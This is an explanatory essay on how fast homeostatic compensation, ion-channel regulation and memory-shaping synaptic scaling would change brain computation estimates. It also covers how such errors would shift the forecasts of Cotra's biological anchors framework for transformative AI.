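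Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, tested what happens when the stabilising term responds to a running average of y instead of its current value. Firing stayed stable when the averaging time was a tenth of the learning timescale, but oscillated when it was twice the learning timescale. In other models, slow compensation leads to runaway activity.

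*Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector* (Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner, 2013) simulated recurrent spiking networks with a realistic plasticity rule to find the limit in realistic units. Activity stayed stable only if homeostasis detected changes in firing rate within seconds to minutes. Zenke and Gerstner think this limit could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, because it depends on details such as the background firing rate, but is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 100. A tenfold error would turn one minute into ten, which is still much faster than synaptic scaling. *The temporal paradox of Hebb and homeostatic plasticity* (Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli, 2017) notes that modellers who used homeostatic plasticity to stabilise Hebbian learning typically had to speed it up by orders of magnitude.

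Zenke and Gerstner conclude that the brain also has rapid compensatory processes, while slow homeostatic plasticity fine-tunes its circuits. One candidate is a weakening of a neuron's other synapses when it fires strongly. Later work has suggested several more:

- *Presynaptic inhibition*: *Presynaptic inhibition rapidly stabilises recurrent excitation in the face of plasticity* proposes that inhibition acting on the sending side of the synapse provides the fast control.
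- *Fast-learning inhibitory synapses*: in *Incremental self-organization of spatio-temporal spike pattern detection*, inhibitory synapses adapt faster than excitatory ones and maintain the balance while synaptic scaling acts slowly.
- *Local inhibition*: Galliano and Keck (2025), in *Interactions between homeostatic plasticity and statistical learning*, propose that several types of inhibitory neuron support both learning and homeostatic plasticity.

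These proposals add a fast process and leave synaptic scaling slow. Other modellers still replace scaling with something faster. For example, *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* uses weight normalisation and adaptive firing thresholds to stabilise a model of visual cortex.

The table shows how much compute fast compensation would use if each update took 4 FLOPs, as in the earlier scaling rule. The last column is for a process that adjusts one firing threshold per neuron instead of every synapse.

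| Interval between updates | Relative to signalling at 1 FLOP per spike | Relative to signalling at 100 FLOPs per spike | One threshold per neuron (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.8 to 8 times | 0.8% to 8% | 8e10 |
| 1 minute | 7% to 67% | 0.07% to 0.7% | 7e9 |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% to 7% | 0.007% to 0.07% | 7e8 |

Fast compensation at every synapse could therefore take more compute than signalling itself under the smallest signalling budget, but it would add little to the largest. A simulation can also use one shared factor per neuron here, because the stabilising term in Oja's rule weakens all of a neuron's synapses by the same percentage. Applying the factor when a spike arrives takes about 2 FLOPs.

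Much of the computation for fast compensation may already be in Carlsmith's estimate, which allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning. Carlsmith puts simple Hebbian rules at roughly 3 to 5 FLOPs per update, so the range leaves room for a stabilising term. Adding separate FLOPs for fast compensation would risk counting it twice.

### Should an estimate count ion channels?

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the brain probably optimises ion channels as well as synapses. To adjust a synapse usefully, the brain has to work out how that synapse contributes to the neuron's firing, and Kording argues that it could do the same for ion channels without extra computation. Ion channels considerably outnumber synapses, so an estimate of the computation used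 for learning would be higher if it scaled with ion channels instead. Kording acknowledges that current techniques measure changes in ion channels very poorly.

A simulation does not have to regulate every channel separately. If a small patch of membrane contains 1,000 identical sodium channels, their combined current depends on how many are open, so the model can store a single density for the patch. In the 1999 experiments on intrinsic plasticity, changing two densities in a model neuron was enough to lower its firing threshold.

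A model needs more parameters if channel densities vary across the cell. Kording guesses that reproducing a neuron's firing would require dividing the neuron into pieces about 10 micrometres long, hundreds or perhaps thousands per neuron. With 1,000 pieces and ten channel types in each, the brain would have 1e15 densities to regulate, as many as the highest estimate of its synapses. Updating each density hourly at 5 FLOPs per update would take 1.4e12 FLOP/s, which is 14% of the lowest signalling estimate and 0.0014% of the highest.

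Simulating the electrical activity of all those pieces would take far more computation. A standard ion-channel model uses about 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, so running one for each piece would take about 1.2e20 FLOP/s. Kording's high-end estimate is similar, at 1e20 FLOP/s, although he reached it by treating each neuron as a small neural network. In a simulation that detailed, the hourly regulation would account for about a hundred-millionth of the computation.

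### Regulation that shapes memory

Homeostatic plasticity may help strengthen memories as well as keep activity in range. *Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling* (Iatropoulos, Gerstner and Brea, 2025) models how sleep might do this. In the model network, each synaptic weight is the product of several factors, such as the amount of transmitter released and the density of receptors. The network repeatedly replays all its stored patterns, adjusts its synapses and then scales them. The model fails without this homeostatic scaling. Over many cycles, the network loses most of its connections, but its memories become more resistant to noise.

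Scaling is still a small part of the arithmetic. It happens once per cycle, after the network has replayed every pattern, and takes roughly as many operations as replaying one. In a network with 100 patterns, it would account for about 1% of the operations. The larger increase may be in memory, since storing two factors per synapse takes twice as much space as storing one weight.

*Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning* (Veneto, Kepçe and colleagues, 2026) models an experiment in which mice learned to avoid a taste. Four hours after training, the mice also avoided a new taste, but by 24 hours they avoided only the original one. When experimenters blocked scaling at excitatory synapses, the mice still avoided the new taste at 24 hours, though not at 48.

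In the model, Hebbian plasticity creates the general memory during training, and scaling makes it specific over the following hours. Blocking all scaling kept the memory general, as did blocking only the scaling of inhibition near the cell body. Blocking only scaling at excitatory synapses made the memory become specific later than usual, while blocking only the scaling of inhibition onto the dendrites made it become specific sooner.

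This is evidence of a possible mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the brain works this way. Only 1,086 of 72,728 parameter settings reproduced the pattern seen in mice, although the roles of the two inhibitory types were consistent across 96% of those. The result also depends on a sudden drop, at the start of training, in a variable that controls the set points. Veneto and colleagues added this drop partly for convenience, and without it the memory never became specific.

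Even if the model is right, its scaling rules would take little computation. Each synapse still follows one rule, whose direction and speed depend on the cell type. The moving set points add two slow variables per neuron. At 10 FLOPs per neuron per hour, updating them across the brain would take 2.8e8 FLOP/s. A simulation could need these operations to form useful memories but still spend almost all its time on signalling.

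### Harder to create or harder to run?

Slow molecular processes may matter more to the difficulty of creating a brain-like AI system than to the computing power needed to run it. Signalling cascades and changes in gene expression can be very complicated, but their slowness limits how much computation they add per second. They can also look more complicated than the function they perform. For example, researchers needed years of experiments to trace the pathway behind synaptic scaling, but a single short equation summarises its effect.

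A programmer who knew the right equation could implement it quickly, but a team without it might spend years looking for a rule that works, or use a great deal of computing power to search for one. Brain FLOP/s does not measure the difficulty of finding the rule, so forecasts based on it have to account for that elsewhere, usually in the estimate of what training requires.

### How biological anchors use brain FLOP/s

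Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors framework, which Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy in 2020, forecasts when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the method. Cotra starts with about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies it by ten, on the assumption that AI systems will be less efficient. The framework then estimates the total computation needed to train such a system in six ways:

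| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 1e24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 1e33 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e36 | 15% |
| Size of the genome | 1e33 | 10% |
| All of evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how long the system must act before it learns how well it did. Cotra's three versions range from minutes to years.

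Cotra then estimates when each total becomes affordable. Cotra assumes that the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years as algorithms improve, and that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run is assumed to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Combining the anchors gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

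### What an error would do to the forecast

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run and multiplies brain FLOP/s by about 1e9 seconds:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Any percentage error in brain FLOP/s produces the same percentage error in the total. Under Cotra's assumptions, better algorithms, cheaper computation and higher spending together double the effective computation available for a training run every 9 to 10 months. An underestimate therefore delays the forecast by 9 to 10 months for each doubling needed to make up the error, or by 1.1 to 1.4 years per doubling if spending stops growing.

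| Change in brain FLOP/s | Lifetime anchor (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude | Delay if spending grows | Delay if spending is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 0.3% | 1.003e24 | 0.001 | About 1 day | About 2 days |
| Doubling | 2e24 | 0.3 | 9 to 10 months | 1.1 to 1.4 years |
| Tenfold rise | 1e25 | 1 | 2.4 to 2.7 years | 3.7 to 4.5 years |

The 0.3% increase is for hourly synaptic scaling with the smallest signalling budget. Rounding 18 years from about 5.7e8 seconds up to 1e9 raises the total much more, by about 76%.

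Even the tenfold rise no longer makes much practical difference to the lifetime anchor. At the 2020 price of $1 for 1e17 FLOP, 1e24 FLOP would have cost $10 million and 1e25 FLOP would have cost $100 million. Both are well below the $1 billion that Cotra projected for a training run in 2025. The supercomputer that ran the CerebroSim brain simulation in 2026 could perform 1e24 FLOP in about 16 months at the speed it sustained then. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the anchor is only slightly above the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If that much computation were enough for human-level AI, developers should soon have reached it almost by accident. A likely reason it was not enough is that human brains start with structure produced by evolution, which the lifetime anchor leaves out.

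The neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, may be more sensitive to errors in the brain estimate. A higher estimate implies a larger model, which needs more training data. If the data requirement rises in proportion to model size, training computation rises with the square of brain FLOP/s. Doubling the brain estimate would then delay the dates these anchors give by about 1.5 years, and a tenfold rise would delay them by about 5 years. Adding 0.3% would delay them by only two or three days. Cotra bases the evolution anchor on the computation in the nervous systems of very simple animals, so it does not use the human brain estimate directly.

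Other uncertainties in the framework are much larger. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation spans four orders of magnitude, or about 10 years under Cotra's growth assumptions. Moving from one horizon length to the next adds three orders of magnitude, or 7 to 8 years. The six anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. In an Astral Codex Ten analysis, changing the weights, the spending limit and the growth rates together moved the median from 2052 to about 2065.

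Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects basing AI forecasts on brain computation, and he expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did. Forecasters can instead extrapolate from the measured performance of AI systems. Those forecasts don't use brain FLOP/s, so the amount of computation homeostatic plasticity requires doesn't affect them.
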